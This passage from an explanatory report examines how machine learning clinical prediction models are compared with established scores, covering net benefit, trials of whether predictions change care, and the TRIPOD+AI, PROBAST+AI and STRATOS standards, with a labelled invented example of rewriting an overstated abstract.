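Even XGBoost achieved only 8% of the highest possible net benefit, which is set by the death rate of about 276 in every 10,000 patients. Its net benefit was 0.00077 higher than EuroSCORE II's, a test trade-off of about 1,300 patients per extra net true positive. Refitting contributed less than a fifth of that difference.

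Whether one more net true positive per 1,300 patients is worth having depends on what it costs. XGBoost used the same 18 predictors that British hospitals already record, so patients would need no extra tests. The costs would be for installing, checking and updating the software, and a health service that operates on some 30,000 people a year might well accept them. If the same advantage had required a new scan, hospitals would have had to pay for 1,300 scans to gain one net true positive, and few would do so.

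Sinha and colleagues describe the advantage differently, as 24 false alarms avoided per 10,000 patients, or 545 in the whole cohort, rather than as deaths flagged or lives saved. They multiplied the difference of about 0.0008 by three, because at a threshold of 25% three false alarms weigh as much as one true positive. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, draw the underlying distinction between net benefit for the treated and net benefit for the untreated. Both versions rank the models in the same order.

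The 545 are also hypothetical. Everyone in the database had the operation, including the patients whose predicted risk was above 25%, so none of them had been denied surgery because of their EuroSCORE II. The data exclude the patients whom surgeons turned down, and a better estimate might have mattered most for them. The paper describes the clinical impact as modest, which seems right.

Few other heart surgery studies allow even this much analysis. Of the 15 in the meta-analysis, only *A Comparison of a Machine Learning Model with EuroSCORE II* (Allyn, Allou and colleagues, 2017) included a decision curve. Benedetto and colleagues' own table has a column headed "Net benefit (%)", but it lists differences in AUC. In a related field, *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* reports that the decision curves for XGBoost and a regression on the same variables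 overlapped closely, and that a simpler model had a higher AUC at other hospitals. The paper advises against assuming that the full XGBoost model is the one to use.

### Objections to net benefit

Surgeons and patients may disagree about how much risk is too much, so any single threshold can seem arbitrary. A decision curve partly addresses this by showing net benefit across a range of thresholds. In the UK data, XGBoost had the highest net benefit at every threshold up to 50%, so surgeons who prefer different thresholds in that range could still agree on the model. When two curves cross within the reasonable range, as they would in the example of 1,000 patients, the better model depends on people's values.

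*Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing models by a local AUC, which is restricted to the relevant thresholds, or by average net benefit over a clinically meaningful range. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC because a minimum sensitivity or specificity can correspond to very different thresholds depending on how common the outcome is. Their argument is persuasive when the aim is to choose a model for use, since a partial AUC still leaves out the harm of each error.

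Another objection is that net benefit is an estimate subject to sampling error, but decision curves are often published without showing this uncertainty. For ADNEX, a rough 95% confidence interval for the advantage in net benefit over treating everyone runs from 0.004 to 0.025, so the test trade-off could be from about 40 to 260 women. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* proposes choosing a few key thresholds and bootstrapping the difference between models at each, because confidence bands around several overlapping curves would be unreadable.

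Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that statistical significance doesn't matter when a decision can't be postponed. A doctor has to treat the next patient somehow, and should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its lead could be due to chance. This argument is convincing when two models are equally easy to use, but less so when a hospital would have to replace a working system, because the hospital can usually wait for more data. In Sinha and colleagues' test set, XGBoost's advantage at the 25% threshold is only about 50 net true positives among some 68,000 patients, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even in a study this large.

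The most serious limitation of net benefit is that it assumes doctors do what the threshold implies. They may ignore the prediction, or may already have known the patient's risk without it. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* that doctors can't conclude from a predicted mortality of 20% that an operation is wrong for a patient without considering the risk of not operating and what the patient wants. Defenders of net benefit can answer that it is an easy way to rule out models that would not help even if everyone followed them. Finding out what people do with the remaining models takes a trial.

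### Trials of whether predictions change care

The clearest recent trial is in ambulance dispatch. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied situations in two Swedish regions where several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher's screen showed which patient a machine learning model rated most at risk. The outcome was whether the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs.

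| How the first patient was chosen | Sickest patient sent the first ambulance |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers alone | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers shown the model's choice | 68.3% |
| Model's choice always followed (estimated) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers followed the model in 80.9% of cases, and the estimates suggest that not following it in the rest lost about 4 points of possible improvement. The model's AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, far below those of the heart surgery models. It could still help because the dispatchers had little information and had to decide immediately.

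The result is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = 0.047), and the researchers stopped after 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 so the study could go into a doctoral thesis. They acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make the result non-significant. The trial also measured who got the ambulance first, which is not the same as whether patients did better.

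*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which forecasts made doctors' survival estimates more accurate but hardly changed their recommendations. Each of 51 American oncologists read three invented cases of advanced lung cancer, estimated how long each patient would live, and then saw a forecast from a fictitious algorithm. The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points, from 54.9%. The share of cases in which the oncologists recommended palliative care rose by 0.7 points, and the share in which they recommended discussing the patient's wishes for future care rose by 1.3 points.

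The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The researchers centred the algorithm's forecasts in months on the answer they counted as correct, so a doctor could score well by copying the forecast. Telling doctors only that a patient's prognosis was good or poor compared with their other patients made no significant difference. But the lack of any effect on decisions is informative, because few real models will ever give doctors forecasts this good. The doctors may have thought all three patients needed the same care whether they had five months or three years to live.

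*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a larger effect. Over a year, an AI system raised alerts for 2,906 hospital patients, and staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of these 1,409 patients and 2.07% of the rest. But the staff's response determined which group a patient was in. A patient whose heart stopped soon after the alert, before staff responded, would presumably have counted in the comparison group, which would make responding to alerts look more effective than it was.

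None of these trials compared two models that differ slightly in accuracy, which is the choice heart surgeons face. Magouliotis and colleagues report that surgeons still use the established scores, and no trial seems to have tested whether replacing EuroSCORE II with machine learning changes their decisions. It would be almost impossible for a trial to show an effect on survival. Even if every extra net true positive in the UK data meant a life saved, mortality would fall only from 2.76% to 2.68%, and a trial would need about 700,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A feasible trial would have to measure a more direct effect on decisions, such as how often surgeons change their plan after seeing the new estimate.

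## What reporting and appraisal standards require

Readers can work out why the two Bristol heart surgery papers found such different gains only because both describe their comparators and test patients in some detail. Reporting checklists are meant to make every paper that informative by listing what researchers should disclose, such as how they built each model and how many patients they tested it on. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that helps readers judge whether a study's methods could have made its results systematically too good or too bad.

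A study can have complete reporting but flawed methods, or the reverse. If researchers tune only their proposed model and say so, their reporting is complete, but their AUC gain is still inflated. Another team might tune both models equally but forget to mention it, so readers can't tell that the gain may be sound.

### What TRIPOD+AI covers

TRIPOD+AI is the main reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, and the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists it for such studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 main items, divided into 52 smaller ones. The checklist applies to both regression and machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version that focused on regression. Six of the smaller items matter most for comparing models.

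| Item | What researchers should report | What readers can learn about an AUC gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Why the study was needed, with references to existing models | Whether there was already a model to beat |
| 12c | The type of model, the reason for choosing it and every step in building it | Whether the comparator received the same care as the new model |
| 12e | The measures used to judge performance and, if relevant, to compare models | How the researchers decided which model was better |
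| 18c and 18d | Where to find the protocol and registration, or a statement that there are none | Whether the researchers planned the comparison in advance |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups | How precise each AUC is |

*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), a supplement, adds detail to each item. Under item 3a, researchers who develop a new model where one already exists should justify doing so, but they can do this in writing alone, without comparing the models. For example, researchers developing a kidney cancer model could cite SSIGN and criticise its age without testing it.

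Item 12c applies separately to each method of building a model, so a paper that compares boosted trees with logistic regression should describe how the researchers tuned both. If they develop several models, they should also explain how they chose which one to present. Readers could then tell whether a reported gain comes from the best of several machine learning models, and whether the researchers chose that model before or after seeing the test results.

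When the comparator is a published score, researchers also explain how they calculated its predictions (item 12g) and describe any recalibration or refitting (item 12f). These details should show whether they used the score unchanged. Item 21 covers the number of patients and outcomes in each analysis, which can vary when data are missing. Because the UroPredict study reports these numbers, readers can see that its comparison with Leibovich 2018 used only 578 of the 1,131 test patients.

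Researchers who did not prepare a protocol or register their study can satisfy items 18c and 18d by saying so. This disclosure is still useful, because readers then know that the researchers could have chosen the comparator after seeing the results.

### A missing comparator and a missing interval

Researchers can follow every item in TRIPOD+AI without comparing their model with a clinical-only baseline or any other model. Item 12e covers comparisons only "if relevant", and the expanded checklist's advice on comparing models applies only when researchers have more than one.

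The checklist also doesn't specifically require a confidence interval for the AUC gain. Under item 23a, researchers give intervals for the measures they named under item 12e, so the gain needs one only if they named the difference in AUC. Otherwise, if they named the AUC, an interval for each model's AUC is enough, even though these two intervals don't show the uncertainty of the gain.

The separate checklist for abstracts has the same gaps. Its 13 items include performance measures and estimates with confidence intervals, but none covers the comparator or the gain over it. Many doctors read only the abstract, so this omission may matter more than the one in the main checklist.

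It would be unfair to call these gaps mistakes, because Collins and colleagues describe their recommendations as a minimum and write that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". They also say the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. Some studies have good reasons to omit a clinical comparator, for example because no model exists for the outcome and the study is only testing whether prediction is possible.

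A checklist can include an item on the comparator without dictating a study's design. Item 18c, for example, requires researchers to disclose whether they have a protocol, but not to write one. A similar item could require them to state which clinical-only model they tested on the same patients, or explain why they tested none.

### How PROBAST+AI detects inflated AUCs

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the main risk-of-bias tool for prediction models, which dates from 2019. The prognosis methods group at Cochrane (2025), an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, highlighted it as the new tool for such models. PROBAST+AI contains 34 "signalling questions" about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. Assessors answer each on a scale from yes to no, where "no" indicates a possible problem. They then use judgement to rate each area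 as low, high or unclear risk, so a single "no" doesn't automatically lead to a high-risk rating.

Sixteen of the questions are about developing a model, and 18 are about evaluating it. Moons and colleagues compare development to manufacturing a drug, which happens once, and evaluation to testing the drug, which can happen many times. They use the term "quality" for development and "risk of bias" for evaluation. How well a model was built doesn't determine whether its AUC was measured accurately. Poor testing can make the AUC far too high even for a well-built model.

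Four of the evaluation questions are aimed directly at inflated AUCs. The right-hand column gives a case or example that each should catch.

| Question, reworded | What it should catch |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers avoid relying on apparent performance alone? | The IVF study with no separate test data, in which machine learning led regression by 0.901 to 0.724 |
| If they rebalanced the data, did they test the model on data they had not rebalanced? | The IVF model with an AUC of 0.927 on a mixture of real and synthetic records |
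| If they split the data, did they stop information leaking from one part to the other? | Copies of the same patient in both the development and test sets |
| If they used cross-validation or bootstrapping, did they repeat every step of model building each time? | Predictors chosen from all the patients before cross-validation began |

Questions in other areas can also help identify inflated AUCs. One is whether every predictor would be available when doctors use the model. Another IVF study would have failed that question because its boosted trees and its regression both used facts known only after treatment had ended. Assessors also consider whether the selected patients are representative, which is doubtful for CARDINAL's main ten-year analysis of 833 of 17,659 patients.

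The last evaluation question is whether the researchers measured performance appropriately, for example by reporting calibration, discrimination and net benefit. A high AUC alone would not be enough for a clear "yes". Checking calibration too would help catch the problem with the heart surgery model, which ranked patients slightly better than EuroSCORE II but predicted risks that were wrong by 20 percentage points on average.

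### Why a low risk of bias doesn't make a comparison fair

Assessors using PROBAST+AI first define the purpose of their review, including the population, the model of interest, the comparator model, the outcome, the timing and the setting. But none of the 34 signalling questions is about whether the comparator was fair. Assessors also rate applicability, which is how well a study matches their own purpose, but these ratings cover the patients, predictors and outcome, not the comparator.

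Moons and colleagues recommend assessing each model in a study separately. This makes sense for judging single AUCs, but it can miss an unfair comparison. Suppose researchers test a neural network and a regression on the same 2,000 patients, none of whom were used to develop either model, and find AUCs of 0.82 and 0.76. Both evaluations are sound, so both could correctly be rated at low risk of bias. But if the regression used a straight line for every predictor and would have reached 0.80 with curves, 0.04 of the 0.06 gain comes from the weak comparator.

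Assessors could notice this problem if they also answered the development questions for the regression, such as whether researchers handled continuous predictors appropriately and dealt with overfitting. They would then catch a badly built regression, but not every unfair comparison. A well-built regression might still have fewer predictors than the network, or the researchers might have chosen an outcome that suits the new model. Assessing each model separately can miss these faults because they concern the comparison between the models.

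Moons and colleagues describe their questions as the minimum and allow assessors to add others. A team reviewing studies of AI and clinical risk factors could add a question about the comparator, such as whether each study had complete benchmarking, with a separate model for every data source. Without such a question, reviewers should be careful about assuming that a study at low risk of bias reports a trustworthy gain.

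### The STRATOS group's core set

STRATOS is an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods for observational studies. Van Calster and colleagues wrote their paper on 32 performance measures for one of its topic groups, and the final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They recommend that studies of models for yes-or-no outcomes report at least:

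- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which shows observed frequencies against predicted risks, preferably as a smooth curve
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the outcome

Calibration curves and plots of predicted risks give different information about a model. A single summary number can hide problems if a model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones. In the ADNEX data, the calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated the risk of ovarian cancer at nearly every level. The plot of predicted risks showed very low predictions for most women with benign tumours and more widely spread predictions for women with cancer.

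Van Calster and colleagues also show how a poor choice of measure can reverse a comparison. When they recalibrated ADNEX to fit the test patients, the Brier score improved and the AUC stayed the same, as expected. But accuracy (the share of women classified correctly) and the F1 score at the 10% threshold got much worse, so choosing between the two versions by either measure would have favored the one with less accurate probabilities.

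They recommend confidence intervals where possible, except for measures of clinical usefulness, on which statisticians disagree. When researchers test a model only on patients from the population used to develop it, they can replace the full calibration plot with the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. The full plot matters more in new hospitals or countries, because differences between populations often worsen calibration.

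The core set is for evaluating one model. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly cover comparisons, although they consider head-to-head tests on the same external data particularly important. They add that measures combining discrimination and calibration, such as the Brier score, are more useful for comparing models than for evaluating one. Researchers can extend the core set to comparisons by reporting all of it for both models, along with the AUC gain and its interval, but they still have to choose the comparator.

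### Unplanned comparisons in cancer papers

In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers make such comparisons. They reviewed 62 papers, published between January and early September 2019, that used machine learning to predict cancer outcomes. They excluded models based on images, genes or other molecular markers, so most of the models used ordinary clinical information.

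Researchers developed more than one model in 36 of the papers and compared the models in the discussion section of 32. None of those 32 papers listed comparison as an aim or included a calculation of how many patients were needed to detect a difference. Detecting an AUC gain of 0.02 can take thousands of patients, so some of the models that appeared better probably did so by chance.

Twenty of the 32 papers named a best model without comparing its results with the others'. The other 12 directly described machine learning as better than regression. Researchers relied on the AUC in 25 papers and also considered calibration in only four. Dhiman and colleagues found that many of the comparisons were unfair, because the machine learning methods could model nonlinear relationships and interactions, while the regressions were often "standard" ones that could not.

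Comparisons with older, published models were weaker still. Researchers made them in 32 of the 62 papers, but only one paper included a formal test of the older model in a validation analysis. In the rest, they compared their own model's performance with the figures in the older model's original paper. Those figures came from different patients, so the differences aren't AUC gains. In 19 of these papers, the researchers still declared their own model better, and they gave a reason for the difference in only nine.

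Some researchers also appear to have chosen which comparisons to report based on their results. In 13 papers, researchers reported analyses that their methods sections didn't mention, including comparisons between machine learning and regression. One team planned five algorithms but reported two, and another planned four models but reported only the "most robust" one. Dhiman and colleagues had no protocol to check for any of the papers, so they may have missed other changes of plan.

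The abstracts left out much of what readers needed to judge the models. Of the 62 abstracts, 38 gave a measure of discrimination, but only 19 of those included a confidence interval. Three gave a measure of calibration, and none gave net benefit or a similar measure. In 11 papers, the authors proposed clinical use as the next step without having assessed whether the model would improve decisions.

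The sample is small and predates TRIPOD+AI, and whether a word such as "superior" is justified is partly a matter of judgement. The figures on aims, sample sizes and calibration depend less on opinion and are more worrying. Dhiman and colleagues saw no reason to expect improvement after 2019, because nobody had yet done much to change how researchers report machine learning studies.

The reviewers' advice on comparisons is more demanding than TRIPOD+AI. They want researchers to plan comparisons in advance, give every model the same flexibility, recruit enough patients to detect a difference and judge models by at least discrimination and calibration. They carried out their review partly to inform TRIPOD+AI, and several of them helped to write it. Under the expanded checklist, researchers should explain how they compared models and what would count as superior performance, but the checklist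 does not cover whether the comparison was fair.

### Have the checklists made papers better?

Only five of the 62 papers in Dhiman and colleagues' sample mentioned a reporting guideline, although the first version of TRIPOD had come out four years earlier. Three used TRIPOD, and two used STROBE, which is designed for cohort studies in general rather than prediction models.

Feng's audit of multimodal models includes papers published from January 2025 on, after TRIPOD+AI appeared. Only about a quarter of them reported the combined model's calibration, which the expanded checklist treats as part of the minimum. The share was smaller among earlier studies, but the audit can't show whether TRIPOD+AI had any effect, because many other things changed over the same period.

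Collins and colleagues themselves describe better reporting as a "potential" benefit. They ask journals to require a completed checklist with each submission and to enforce it, and funders to make the checklist a condition of grants. This seems more promising than relying on authors to use the checklist voluntarily, because an editor can at least see from it which page the calibration results should be on.

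Some newer guidance goes further than TRIPOD+AI on comparisons, but it covers only heart disease. Isaksen and colleagues set a minimum of one reference model without machine learning, and the American Heart Association advises giving an interval for the gain. The FDA's conditions for breast cancer risk software don't require a clinical comparator.

*AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation* describes a 2026 report in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that defines performance measures in machine-readable form. Software could use these definitions to check papers for missing measures and help buyers compare systems. This could make it easier to check whether a paper gives an AUC for a clinical-only model, but someone would still have to decide whether the paper needed one.

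### Rewriting an overstated abstract

An invented example shows how much a few missing facts can matter. Suppose researchers build a model that predicts death within a year in people with heart failure. It combines a neural network's reading of a heart MRI scan with 12 routine clinical predictors. Their abstract contains this sentence:

> Our novel deep learning model accurately predicted one-year mortality (AUC 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.84), significantly outperformed the traditional risk score and can guide treatment.

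The sentence gives a performance estimate with a confidence interval, which satisfies one of the abstract checklist's three items for results. The other two are the number of patients and outcomes, and a summary of the predictors. An abstract could satisfy all three without showing how the model compares with a good clinical baseline. The researchers have the figures to show this comparison, all from the same 4,000 patients, of whom 600 died.

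| Model | AUC | Deaths predicted | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score, unchanged | 0.72 | 810 | 0.026 |
| Logistic regression on the 12 clinical predictors | 0.80 | 625 | 0.050 |
| The same predictors plus the AI reading of the MRI | 0.82 | 652 | 0.054 |

The new model's AUC is 0.10 higher than the published score's, but a regression that needs no MRI accounts for 0.08 of that. A more informative version would be:

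> We tested the models in 4,000 patients with heart failure at three hospitals not involved in development, 600 of whom died within a year. Adding an AI reading of the heart MRI to a logistic regression on 12 routine clinical predictors raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 (gain 0.02, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.034). The regression predicted 625 deaths and the combined model 652. At a decision threshold of 20%, net benefit rose from 0.050 to 0.054.

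The scan probably adds a little information. Calibration was slightly worse for the combined model, which predicted about 9% too many deaths, than for the regression, which predicted about 4% too many. The full paper should show both calibration curves, because totals can hide errors that cancel out.

The rise in net benefit corresponds to 12 more deaths correctly flagged and 16 fewer false alarms among 4,000 patients. Since each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correctly flagged death, this is equivalent to flagging 16 more deaths, or one for every 250 patients scanned. That might be reasonable if the patients were having the scan anyway, but it would be expensive if they weren't.

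The rewrite leaves out "novel", "accurately" and "significantly outperformed" because readers can judge from the figures. It also drops the claim that the model can guide treatment, because the study measured predictions, not what doctors did with them. It is about three times as long but still fits in an ordinary abstract. Researchers whose hospital uses the published score could add its AUC of 0.72, as long as they keep the regression in the comparison.

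### Questions for readers

Someone reading a paper that reports an AUC gain can look for answers to these questions:

- What exactly was the comparator, and did the researchers use it unchanged, recalibrate it, refit it or build it themselves?
- Did it include all the routine clinical information that doctors would already have?
- Did both models face the same patients, and were those patients kept out of building and choosing the models?
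- How many models did the researchers try, and did they plan the comparison beforehand?
- Is there a confidence interval for the gain itself?
- How well calibrated were both models in the test patients?
- At a threshold doctors would use, how much did net benefit change, and how many patients would need an extra test for each additional true positive?
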